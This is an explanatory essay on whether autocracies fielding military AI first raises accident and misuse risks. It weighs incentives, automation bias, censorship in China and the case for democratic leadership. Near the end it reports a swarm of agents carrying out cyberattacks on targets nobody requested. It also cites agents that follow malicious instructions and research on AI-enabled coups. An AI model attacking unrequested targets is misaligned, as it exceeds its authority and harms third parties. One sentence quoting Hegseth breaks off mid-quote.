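# Would autocracies leading in military AI raise the risk of accidents and misuse? The claim, the case for democratic leadership, and the evidence

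## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to schedule transport, sort intelligence, recommend targets and guide weapons. Some security analysts and officials argue that accidents and unethical uses will become more likely if authoritarian governments are the first to field powerful military AI, and that investment by democracies and their allies would steer the technology towards responsible use. The argument matters for defence budgets, export controls and arms control.

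The fullest official version of the claim comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress created to advise on AI and defence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), NSCAI judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could deliver safe and lawful autonomous weapons. It found "little evidence" that US competitors had equally rigorous procedures, and added that Russia had a history of deploying risky and under-tested systems. NSCAI concluded that the United States must lead the effort to reduce the risks.

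NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg made a similar point in October 2021, telling reporters that "we see authoritarian regimes racing to develop new technologies" (quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO aimed to "lead by example", shape norms for responsible use and guard against adversaries' use of AI. Outside government, Drexel and Kelley drew a parallel with Chernobyl in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), saying that "authoritarian crisis bungling" there made a failure of simple safety measures worse.

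The AI company Anthropic argues more broadly in *2028* (2026) that democracies must lead, because the political systems in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for it. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and so has a stake in the policies it recommends. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, treats this line as the core of Amodei's position.

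These speakers differ in what they argue. NATO's strategy contains no claim that autocracies have more accidents, and Anthropic writes mostly about general-purpose models. The full argument combines points from several of them, and most of it comes from NSCAI.

### Terms

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons. Much of this use is routine. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the first significant American use of military AI to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped planners move people and supplies in the 1990s.

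An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The Chinese manufacturer Ziyan advertises its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of such strikes, though an advertisement is weak evidence of what a drone can do. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a human, who decides. Israel's Lavender and Gospel are decision-support systems that help find targets using satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. In practice the difference between the two categories can be small, since an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is deciding very little.

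States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the same disagreement around the Pentagon's current push to put AI into weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposed a definition based on how systems behave, which would separate weapons that rely on modern AI from older automatic ones. The choice of definition affects who counts as leading. American weapons have had some autonomous functions for over eighty years, according to NSCAI, and automatic defences against incoming missiles already protect ships and bases. If those systems count, a democracy moved first long ago, but the lead is still undecided if only weapons built on machine learning count.

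An autocracy is a state whose rulers cannot lose power through free elections, such as China under the Communist Party. Autocracies also include military regimes and personalist regimes. In a personalist regime, a single leader rules and no elite body can punish or remove him; many scholars classify Vladimir Putin's Russia this way. A democracy is a state whose voters can remove their rulers, such as the United States. This definition covers only how a government gains and loses office, so whether a democracy's army obeys the law of war has to be checked separately.

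The first mover is the state that first fields a military AI capability at useful scale, which need not be the state that invented it. For example, the inventor Robert Fulton offered a submarine to the British Admiralty roughly a century before Germany sent submarines to war in 1914, as the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). The United States is one of today's candidates, and it is moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon leaders set near-term deadlines in December 2026 for establishing that command.

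### Accidents and misuse

An accident is harm that the state using a system did not intend, such as hitting the wrong target, friendly fire or escalation. Misuse is deliberate use that violates the law of war or human rights, including repression at home.

In 2003 American Patriot air-defence missiles killed friendly forces. The missile-tracking system had misidentified friend as foe and, by Horowitz's account, the people relying on it had false confidence in its identification. Nobody wanted that result. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities got what they wanted. State security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to control the Uyghur population, at a scale that Anthropic argues human enforcers alone could not have reached. (Police and security agencies ran most of this, so it is a case of state AI more than of military AI,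 but an army could run the same tools in occupied territory.)

A democracy had the accident and an autocracy committed the abuse. One case of each proves nothing about either type of government, but the pair shows why regime type might affect the two risks differently. Accidents depend on testing, training and whether subordinates dare to report faults, and a dictator may want to avoid them as much as an elected minister does. Misuse depends on what rulers want and who can stop them. Better engineering makes a system misfire less often, but it also makes the system more useful to a repressive government.

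### The links in the argument

Stated in full, the argument has five links, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Autocracies field powerful military AI first. Fielding dates would settle this, given a fixed definition.
2. Autocracies accept more accident risk. Accident rates and testing practices are the relevant record.
3. Autocracies misuse the technology more, in war or against their own people.
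4. A democratic lead lowers both risks. For this to hold, the leader must spend some of its lead time (how long it could delay fielding a system and still be first) on testing and restraint.
5. Democracies keep their own rules, and other states follow them.

Each of these is disputed. On who automates first, for example, Horowitz argues that autocrats distrust their soldiers and may welcome machines that replace them, while the AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that autocrats are especially unwilling to delegate consequential decisions to people or machines.

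The claims about autocracies compare them with democracies, while the claims about a democratic lead predict what will happen if the ranking of the competing states changes. Even if the comparison shows that autocracies are much worse, it cannot establish that prediction.

In an invented example, a careless autocracy has five serious AI accidents a year and a careful democracy has two. The democracy then pulls ahead by shortening its tests, and its accidents rise to four. The autocracy sees itself falling behind and shortens its own tests, and its accidents rise to eight. The autocracy is still the more dangerous of the two, as its critics say, but the democratic lead has made the world less safe by raising the total from seven accidents a year to twelve. Analysts call this a safety race to the bottom, in which rivals cut testing because each fears the other will field a system first. Scharre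 (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, treats it as a real danger of military AI competition but denies that the competition amounts to an arms race.

This worry about democracies also has some basis in practice. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). In a passage reproduced in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that commanders must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". Alignment is how closely an AI system does what its makers intend. The memo doesn't show that accidents have happened, but it fits poorly with the idea that a leading democracy will use its lead to slow down.

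A democratic lead in new systems may also fail to reduce misuse, because it does not remove the cameras and databases that an autocracy already owns. Anthropic would reply that frontier models make repression cheaper and more pervasive, so keeping them from autocracies at least limits its growth. That is plausible, but limiting the growth of repression is a smaller benefit than lowering risk overall.

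The rule NSCAI relies on most is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Pentagon policy. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Because it is department policy, a later secretary can rewrite it. It is even harder to establish whether other states follow such rules, since signing a non-binding text, such as the February 2023 Political Declaration on military AI (Perry World House, *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026), is little evidence of how a state behaves.

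Conversely, a democratic lead might reduce accidents even if autocracies are no more careless than other states. This could happen if a comfortable lead allows any state to be patient.

### How operators and software fail together

Automation bias is the tendency of people to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, whose work Horowitz cites, gave some participants in a monitoring task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its recommendations even when their training and other, fully valid indicators contradicted them. A laboratory task differs from operating a missile battery, but the Patriot case followed a similar pattern, and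 did so without modern AI.

The best-known counterexample comes from an autocracy. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated an American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported to his superiors that it was a malfunction.

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three periods: overconfidence, then excessive distrust as the technology disappoints, then calibration, when belief roughly matches performance. Consistent with this, he and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to overconfidence. This suggests a risk for any country that wants to be first, democratic or autocratic, because it would field its systems when its operators have the least experience with them.

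The second weakness is in the software. In a common form of machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as images of vehicles, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The engineers don't write a rule for identifying a tank, so the program relies on a statistical fit to the examples. Specialists call such systems brittle because they can fail when snow, smoke or a new style of camouflage changes how a vehicle looks, yet still return an answer, sometimes with high confidence.

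War often puts AI systems in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers would have to train a nuclear early-warning program on simulations, for example, because there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks for it to learn from. Enemies can also corrupt training data or feed sensors false signals. Testing is hard too, because testers can only try the situations they think of. Scharre quotes a 2017 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, which warned that it was "not clear" that the usual methods for checking software would work on such systems at all. Models have improved enormously since then, and broader training leaves fewer situations unfamiliar, but adversaries look for the ones that remain.

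The two weaknesses multiply. Suppose a system misidentifies one aircraft in a hundred, and an alert operator catches nine of every ten mistakes. One identification in a thousand is then wrong and goes uncaught. If the battery is moved somewhere unfamiliar, the system might err ten times in a hundred, and an operator who has come to trust it after months of correct answers might catch only half of those errors. Five in a hundred would then go uncaught, fifty times as many. These figures are illustrative, but the two error rates multiply in general, which is why "a human in the loop" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Neither weakness depends on the form of government, though the form of government might affect how long a military tests a system before fielding it and whether a lieutenant who thinks the machine is wrong feels free to act on that judgment.

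### Why direct evidence is scarce

The ideal test would compare the rate of AI accidents and abuses per system in use across regime types, but nobody can do this yet. Horowitz writes that military AI is still mostly experimental, and that the evidence needed to assess its nuclear uses empirically does not exist.

Secrecy distorts the little evidence there is, in both directions. Over 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020, a figure that Scharre can cite because the United States publishes it. Comparing only published records will therefore tend to make the more open state look more accident-prone. When procedures are compared, the bias favors the more open state. NSCAI observed that Russia and China had published nothing like Directive 3000.09 and that their processes were secret, "if they exist at all", and inferred that both countries probably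 lacked equivalent safeguards. The inference may well be correct, but the Commission had evidence only that they had not published any.

Attribution is also difficult. Outsiders can seldom tell from wreckage whether software chose the target, a person approved the software's choice, or a person chose the target without software. A government may blame a malfunction for a strike it intended, or claim human control that it never had, and outsiders cannot inspect the code to check. This uncertainty undermines the distinction between accident and misuse.

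Researchers reason from related cases. Scharre, for instance, points to the Soviet and Russian submarine fleet, which has had a much higher accident rate than the American fleet. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns reactors, hulls and crews, so how well it applies to AI depends on whether the habits behind those accidents, such as skimping on maintenance or not reporting faults, also affect how a military tests and supervises software.

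## The case that autocracies moving first makes accidents and misuse likelier

There are few records of military AI in use, so people who expect autocracies to handle it badly argue mainly from incentives. In their view, a ruler who distrusts his soldiers wants to replace them with machines, and companies cannot refuse to supply the software. The officers who test it are afraid to report failures and under pressure to move quickly because of a national campaign for technological leadership. Censors then suppress news of anything that goes wrong. They argue that these conditions reinforce one another and leave the ruler with a force that will fire on his own citizens when ordered.

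The arguments about distrusted soldiers, hidden faults and obedient weapons apply to autocracies in general, while those about state-led sprints and compliant companies are based on Chinese history and law.

### Rulers who distrust their soldiers

In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Horowitz thought that the usual focus on wealthy democracies, especially the United States and its drones, might miss important trends. His later work on nuclear strategy sets out the argument about autocrats.

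Other things being equal, autocrats have a stronger motive than elected governments to automate their armed forces. An autocrat's army protects him from foreign enemies, but it can also overthrow him. Many autocrats therefore promote officers for loyalty more than skill and set up rival forces to balance one another, which political scientists call coup-proofing. Both measures make the army worse at fighting. Automation could help autocrats avoid this problem. A fighter squadron needs pilots, and each pilot could turn his aircraft against the regime. If the aircraft fly by remote control or by software, a small group of loyalists can run a larger force from command posts that the ruler controls. Elected governments have less to gain from this, and Horowitz notes that the United States, Britain and Israel regularly describe their trained professionals as the key to their success.

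Horowitz connects moving first to accidents in his discussion of nuclear weapons. A ruler may fear that officers who secretly oppose him would disobey an order to launch, and algorithms could reduce the number of people he has to rely on. Horowitz thinks such rulers might accept more risk in dangerous uses of AI for that reason. The same logic could hold for conventional weapons. A ruler who wants protection against a coup may accept a machine that confuses friend and foe more often than the crew it replaces, as long as it follows orders more reliably, whereas a defence minister who cares only about fighting power would reject it.

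In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes what scholars call the loyalty-competence trade-off. Capable subordinates are best placed to betray a dictator, so he appoints mediocre ones, and his state then makes bad decisions and cannot handle crises. Gunitsky writes that AI seems to offer two ways out of this trade-off, because the dictator can use it to watch his subordinates more closely or to replace them.

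Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that a ruler can solve the problem of unreliable officers by replacing them with AI. Somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge that work himself. He would still depend on unreliable people, though fewer of them. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that once auctioned the empire. They imagine a repeat of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow, in which engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay alerts by a few hours or disable a recognition system without anyone in the palace noticing. The Kremlin already treats such people as hard to replace. When IT specialists began to flee Russia after February 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes.

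This gives a ruler good reason to hesitate, though perhaps not to forgo military AI, since a few dozen well-paid engineers may be easier to watch than an officer corps. Horowitz himself expects autocrats to look sceptical of AI at first, because they dislike delegating the use of force to anything. He also sees a tension with coup-proofing, because a ruler who concentrates his forces in a few automated command posts gives up the rival units that used to check one another.

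A second difficulty is that military weakness could produce the same behaviour as autocracy. A state that doubts it could strike back after a nuclear attack has more reason to tolerate unreliable automation. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might feel this temptation, and he suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers could come from its sense that its conventional forces are inferior. A democracy with the same doubt would feel the same pressure. Evidence that autocracies automate sooner would therefore not be enough to show that they do so because they fear their own soldiers.

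### Faults that nobody reports

Suppose a targeting program confuses ambulances with troop carriers in fog, and the captain who runs the trials notices. In any army, reporting this would delay the project and annoy his superiors. In an autocracy, it may also embarrass someone whose position depends on pleasing the leader, and the captain has no free press, independent court or opposition party to turn to. So he repeats the trial in clear weather and reports only that result. The engineers never learn of the failure, so they don't retrain the program, and the general deploys it believing it passed. This problem is worst for a first mover, because it can't learn from another army's public mistakes.

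The example is invented, but Hannah Kelley, who wrote the 2023 article on China with Bill Drexel, cites real cases like it. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, she recalled how officials harassed, detained and discredited the doctors and journalists who raised the alarm about COVID in Wuhan, as well as people who had earlier warned about SARS and about blood transfusions contaminated with HIV. Kelley argues that potential whistleblowers can see both the punishment and how little the warnings achieved, so many will keep quiet. These are public-health cases, and an army might handle warnings differently. All armies keep weapon faults secret, so the gap between autocracies and democracies could be smaller for weapons than for public health.

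Fear can also spoil the data that software learns from. Citizens who expect punishment disguise what they think, so software learns less about them from their posts. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). In an experiment using data on censorship in China, Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more past censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal their real preferences, and more data did not easily fix the problem. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) conclude more broadly in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI distorts decision-making and makes dictators more dangerous.

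How much Yang's result applies to military AI depends on where the data come from. Censorship doesn't change what an enemy tank looks like, so the result matters little for software that recognises vehicles. It matters more for software that relies on what people are willing to reveal, such as a system that predicts unrest in an occupied town or assesses whether a brigade is ready to fight.

AI could solve the problem of subordinates misleading a dictator. If he cannot trust a captain's report, he can have software compare it with the sensor logs. China tried something similar with its civil servants. Gunitsky recounts that its Zero Trust system compared records from over 150 state databases and identified 8,700 officials for embezzling or favouring relatives, without relying on informants who had interests of their own. But local governments began rolling the system back in 2019 under pressure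 from the officials it monitored, apparently because it worked so well.

Even a monitoring system that survives such resistance needs a threshold for flagging people, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that no threshold is safe for an autocrat. In a city of a million people where 100 are plotting against the government, a program with a low threshold might catch 90 plotters but wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. With a higher threshold, it might wrongly flag only 1,000 people but catch 50 plotters. (The numbers are illustrative.) Better software reduces both kinds of error, but the ruler must still choose between provoking more innocent people and missing more plotters.

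To choose well, the ruler needs to know which error is growing, but officials and citizens may hide problems from him. Beijing judges local officials on stability, so they have reason to manipulate the figures. Citizens avoid surveillance by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. The leadership may not learn that it has overreached until people protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the resulting pattern "threshold whiplash", in which the state tightens control and then abruptly loosens it. Their example is the zero-COVID policy. Officials rigidly enforced lockdowns for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on December 7 Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules.

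Any army that uses software to look for insurgents faces the same choice of threshold for flagging people. Democracies have an advantage at home, where people whom the police wrongly flag can complain, sue or vote. That advantage shrinks abroad, because the residents of an occupied city can't vote in the occupier's elections and depend on its journalists, courts and soldiers to take up their case.

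### Sprints, censorship and crises in China

Drexel and Kelley, who worked together at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argue that in China a state push for speed makes these reporting failures worse. They wrote in Foreign Affairs that today's AI sprint would not be the first time Beijing's haste invited disaster.

According to this argument, the government directs money towards its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so a laboratory gains more from an early success than from more testing. Some projects fail badly, officials mismanage the response, and censors keep the details from the public. The public therefore stays enthusiastic, the next laboratory learns nothing from the failure, and the pressure for speed continues. In the interview with Webster, Kelley spoke of "state-induced disaster amnesia". She cited figures in which about 80% of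 Chinese people were more optimistic than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. In her view, Americans had once been as hopeful about technology but had learned from hard lessons that Chinese media do not report.

Drexel and Caleb Withers made the boldest version of the claim in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They see an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will originate in China, because the Communist Party is accelerating development, has a record of mismanaging crises and censors information about accidents. The catastrophes they consider include an accidental exchange of fire started by AI in command systems, but also financial meltdowns and biological weapons, so the claim extends well beyond military AI. Their precedents for the rushed development are the Great Leap Forward (Mao's disastrous industrial drive), China's commercial satellite launches and some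 of its infrastructure projects abroad.

Precedents like these make the worry reasonable, but they don't show how often rushed projects fail. Disasters are easy to find in a country of 1.4 billion people. A fair test would also count the projects that Beijing rushed and that went well, and would count American crash programmes the same way.

Drexel and Withers also write that countries that see themselves as slightly behind in a technology race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up, and they apply this to Beijing. This counts against the claim about moving first. If they are right, some of the danger comes from China being behind and would shrink if China took the lead, though the habits of censorship and poor crisis management would remain.

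China's official position has also moved since 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over two years in how China's AI community discusses safety. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) reports that an official Chinese framework pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures and recommends a system for assessing AI safety. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds signs that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI disasters as severe as a major natural disaster or worse. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent AI risks.

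Kelley had wondered whether earlier gestures of this kind were for show. Drexel held to the original judgment in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which names China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" as probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk. Drexel is right to distinguish rules from habits. China's new AI safety association brings together leading experts, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) finds that the association faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence. Safety can also mean something different in Beijing, where the 2025 version of the official framework counts "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. A regulator focused on subversive chatbot output may never test whether a model fails in fog.

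Almost all of this evidence, on both sides, is civilian. Neither a framework for commercial models nor the Wuhan outbreak shows how the People's Liberation Army tests a targeting system. The United States has also been accused of cutting corners for speed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China is now used to justify abandoning risk-analysis methods that American nuclear researchers developed during the Cold War.

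### Weapons that do not refuse an order

An autocrat may want autonomous weapons mainly for use at home. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, made this argument in 2016 on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva. She began with a theory of political survival by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a leader stays in office by rewarding a "winning coalition", the group whose support he cannot do without. He must also reward the police and soldiers who carry out repression, because they can refuse to continue. Machines need no rewards and cannot object to a policy. If the ruler links armed machines to facial recognition and to records of where people go and what they post, he can frighten both the population and the coalition without paying a large force. Repression would then no longer depend on people being willing to carry it out, which would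 remove one of the oldest restraints on misuse.

Gunitsky describes a small civilian parallel from Russian television. Shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto a news broadcast with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, has since said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that this has advantages: "They won't get arrested, and the police won't search their homes."

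Roff expected the objection that every ruler needs institutions staffed by people. She accepted that this had been true in nearly every case so far, but replied that nobody had yet seen a system of oppression that could do without human enforcers. She also granted that a terrorised population might eventually rise up, though she thought this would depend on the regime's money, foreign aid and technology, and that one ruler's success would attract imitators. A reader who commented on the article thought that much less automation would be enough. If riot-control robots needed remote operators, the reader argued, a few armed loyalists could stand guard over many unarmed operators, and digital records would show who had hesitated.

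Ten years later, critics still argue that autocrats depend on people. Surveillance can find a dissident, but *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that the enforcers who must then act against him can shirk, defect or disobey. A drone that can shoot into a crowd still can't run a prison or interrogate a suspect. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) adds that activists use AI too, to organise and to expose corruption that autocrats would once have kept hidden. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* also questions whether AI favours autocracy overall, though it accepts that surveillance has made anonymous organising significantly harder. These are good reasons to doubt that a dictator can automate everything, but Roff's argument survives in a weaker form, because a ruler who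 needs a tenth as many willing gunmen can find them much more easily.

Engineers could also build machines that refuse some orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) study how a small group might use AI to seize power. In Forethought's summary of the paper, they recommend that developers make AI systems follow the law and decline to assist with coups. This would help most in countries where the law binds the ruler, because a ruler who writes the law can use it to make law-abiding machines obey.

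The same research suggests that democracies could face this problem too. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of an institution could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, and an elected president heads such institutions. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate have quietly protected democracy, and that AI surveillance will allow autocrats to root them out unless democracies create new legal protections. A democracy that builds an army of machines that obey without question therefore takes a risk with its own future, even if its present leaders would never misuse them.

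In Roff's scenario, modern militaries develop the weapons, and regimes that could never have built them buy them openly or on the black market. So an autocrat can get them even if a democracy moves first. Her argument is a strong reason to control exports of autonomous weapons, but a weaker reason to build them sooner.

### Companies that cannot refuse the state

The remaining argument is about how AI passes from Chinese companies to the Chinese army. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that the gravest risks of Chinese AI come from the political system around it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 compels every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work, and the cybersecurity law requires cooperation with the security services. The military-civil fusion strategy aims to remove the barriers between commercial research and military use. Later rules on algorithms and generative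 AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

Suppose engineers at a Chinese company believe their model is too unreliable to choose targets. In a democracy, their employer could turn down the contract or challenge the government in court. Remler writes that Chinese companies have neither the legal grounds nor the "political space to refuse" a request from the party. The army can therefore get the model sooner, but this may raise the risk of accidents because the people who know the model's faults best have no right to hold it back. They also cannot withhold it from the secret police, who could misuse it.

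Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, and reports that AI agents based on models from one of them, DeepSeek, were 12 times more likely than American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. In a military system, that flaw would give an enemy a way to take control. But the figure describes commercial agents, and an army might fix the flaw before using the model. Remler also works at CNAS, where Drexel, Kelley and Withers developed their case, so the two arguments about China are not fully independent.

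He concedes that "practical friction" slows the army's adoption of commercial AI. Even with a legal right to a model, the army still needs suitable data, secure computers and trained crews. Gunitsky's point about praetorians also applies, because private companies build China's most advanced models. These companies may not refuse the army, but they can work slowly, since a ruler who cannot judge their engineers' work cannot easily tell reluctance from technical difficulty.

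Few other autocracies have companies like these to command. Gunitsky expects most of them to rent their AI from abroad, which gives the supplier's government some control. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years, but the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate its flagship data centre. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until Washington lifted the controls on June 30.

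Chinese developers weaken that control by releasing their models with open weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's permission. A dictator with enough computers and a few engineers can use one that no foreign government can switch off. He would still be adopting a system that others had built, usually months after they had it. China is the realistic candidate among autocracies to move first with the most advanced models, and evidence about how other dictatorships treat their armies only partly applies to it. China's ruling party has kept control of the army since 1949, and a leader who fears a coup less than most dictators do has less need for machines to protect him from one.

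## The case for democratic leadership

Supporters of democratic leadership have to explain how extra spending by the United States and its allies would lead to fewer accidents and abuses. Even if autocracies would handle military AI badly, democracies could put the effort into a treaty instead of building more of it. Between them, supporters describe four routes. First, a stronger democratic force makes aggression less rewarding. Second, a lead gives the leading country time to test its systems. Third, the countries that buy, sell and connect the most systems can set standards for them. Fourth, courts, legislatures, reporters and unwilling engineers can stop a democratic government that misuses military AI.

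Supporters differ, often without saying so, about how far ahead democracies need to be.

### Keeping up, leading and dominating

The most modest version of the case is that democracies should not fall behind. In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Michèle Flournoy argued that a pause would be a mistake, because China was working hard to overtake the United States, and that the Pentagon should adopt "responsible AI" faster. Flournoy was the Pentagon's head of policy under President Obama, and the article discloses that she has advised Shield AI and Rhombus Power, two companies whose military AI it praises. Nurkin and Konaev (2022) also warned against falling behind in *Eye to eye in AI*, an Atlantic Council report partly funded by the company Accrete AI. They cited an estimate that the Chinese army spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which seemed to match the American military's AI budget.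 Even Bauschard (2026), who criticises the race in *The Race to What?*, accepts that if China develops better drones, the United States needs drones and defences that can counter them.

A stronger version holds that democracies should stay ahead of rivals who remain capable. NSCAI took this position in 2021. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which sell computing services to governments. NATO's aim to "lead by example" also fits this position, and NATO has an institutional interest in saying so because it exists partly to agree common standards. In June 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

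The strongest version of the case is that democracies should dominate, so that no autocracy could resist them. In the "The Free World Must Prevail" section of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, describes superintelligence as a decisive military advantage that authoritarians could use to conquer the world. Amodei reached a similar conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, scale up quickly and keep the chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use military superiority as a stick and offer a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to countries that support it. Daily Maverick (2024) summarised the military half as an "unbreachable defence ecosystem" for the West. Amodei called the strategy an "entente", and the physicist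 Max Tegmark, who opposes it, writes that it is gaining ground in American and allied circles.

These versions are easily confused. Flournoy warns about falling behind but fears losing "military superiority", which only a leader has. The budget figures have the same problem. If China spends about as much as the United States, that is a reason to keep spending, but it is little evidence of whether dominance is possible or wise.

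In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that democracies should aim to dominate in AI rather than only keep up with autocracies. He considers a world in which several powers have equally strong AI and none can defeat the others. Each could still repress its own population, and people living under an autocracy would have no powerful AI of their own to resist with, so a balance of power would protect only democracies. He also doubts that a balance would last. AI already helps to build the next generation of AI, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead, and he wants to be sure that an autocracy does not reach that point first. If this effect is as strong as he thinks, a country that aims only to keep up will eventually lose. If it is weaker, aiming only to keep up is much safer than he allows.

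### Deterrence

Flournoy's main example is a war over Taiwan. China would fight close to home and could mass its forces, while the United States would have to send fewer units over a long distance. Large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft and vessels could make up part of the difference.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100, expects losses of 40 from an invasion whether or not it succeeds, and puts its chance of success at 60%. The expected gain is 60 minus 40, or 20, so Beijing has a reason to invade. If drones cut the chance of success to 30%, the expected result is a loss of 10. Real governments don't calculate this precisely, but most theories of deterrence rest on some version of this comparison between expected gains and losses.

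Deterrence doesn't require the defender to be ahead, only to make an attack unlikely to succeed. Enough drones might do that even if they were no better than China's. So deterrence mainly supports keeping up. It supports leading only if AI gives a large advantage to whichever side fields it first, as Flournoy expects. She argues that the first military to adopt AI at scale will make faster, better-informed decisions and have networks that keep working under attack. Amodei goes further and argues that drones, cyberdefences and other countermeasures will work only if they are backed by comparably powerful AI.

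Deterrence would reduce accidents and misuse indirectly, by preventing wars in which friendly fire and massacres occur. But forces that deter each other also patrol close together, where misidentifying one aircraft could start a war that neither side wants. Deterrence also does little for people whom an autocracy represses at home. Amodei wants a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" to contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but the more direct means he suggests are nonmilitary: refusing to sell them chips, using democratic intelligence services to weaken them from within, and building an international taboo.

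### Money and time for testing

According to Flournoy, few Pentagon staff in 2023 knew enough to judge whether an AI tool met the department's own standards, and the department had yet to build up the necessary test processes and platforms. Money would help directly, because a department with more engineers, better data and more test ranges is more likely to discover, for example, that its software confuses ambulances with troop carriers in fog. The department can make these improvements whether it is ahead of China or behind, so this argument for allied investment depends less on winning a race than the others do.

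A lead would also give democracies time, because only a leader can delay and still be first. In the autumn of 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) applied this idea to the most advanced commercial models. It called for American companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years spent on making models do what their makers intend could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. But he does not want democracies to give up first place to get those years. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he says any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes.

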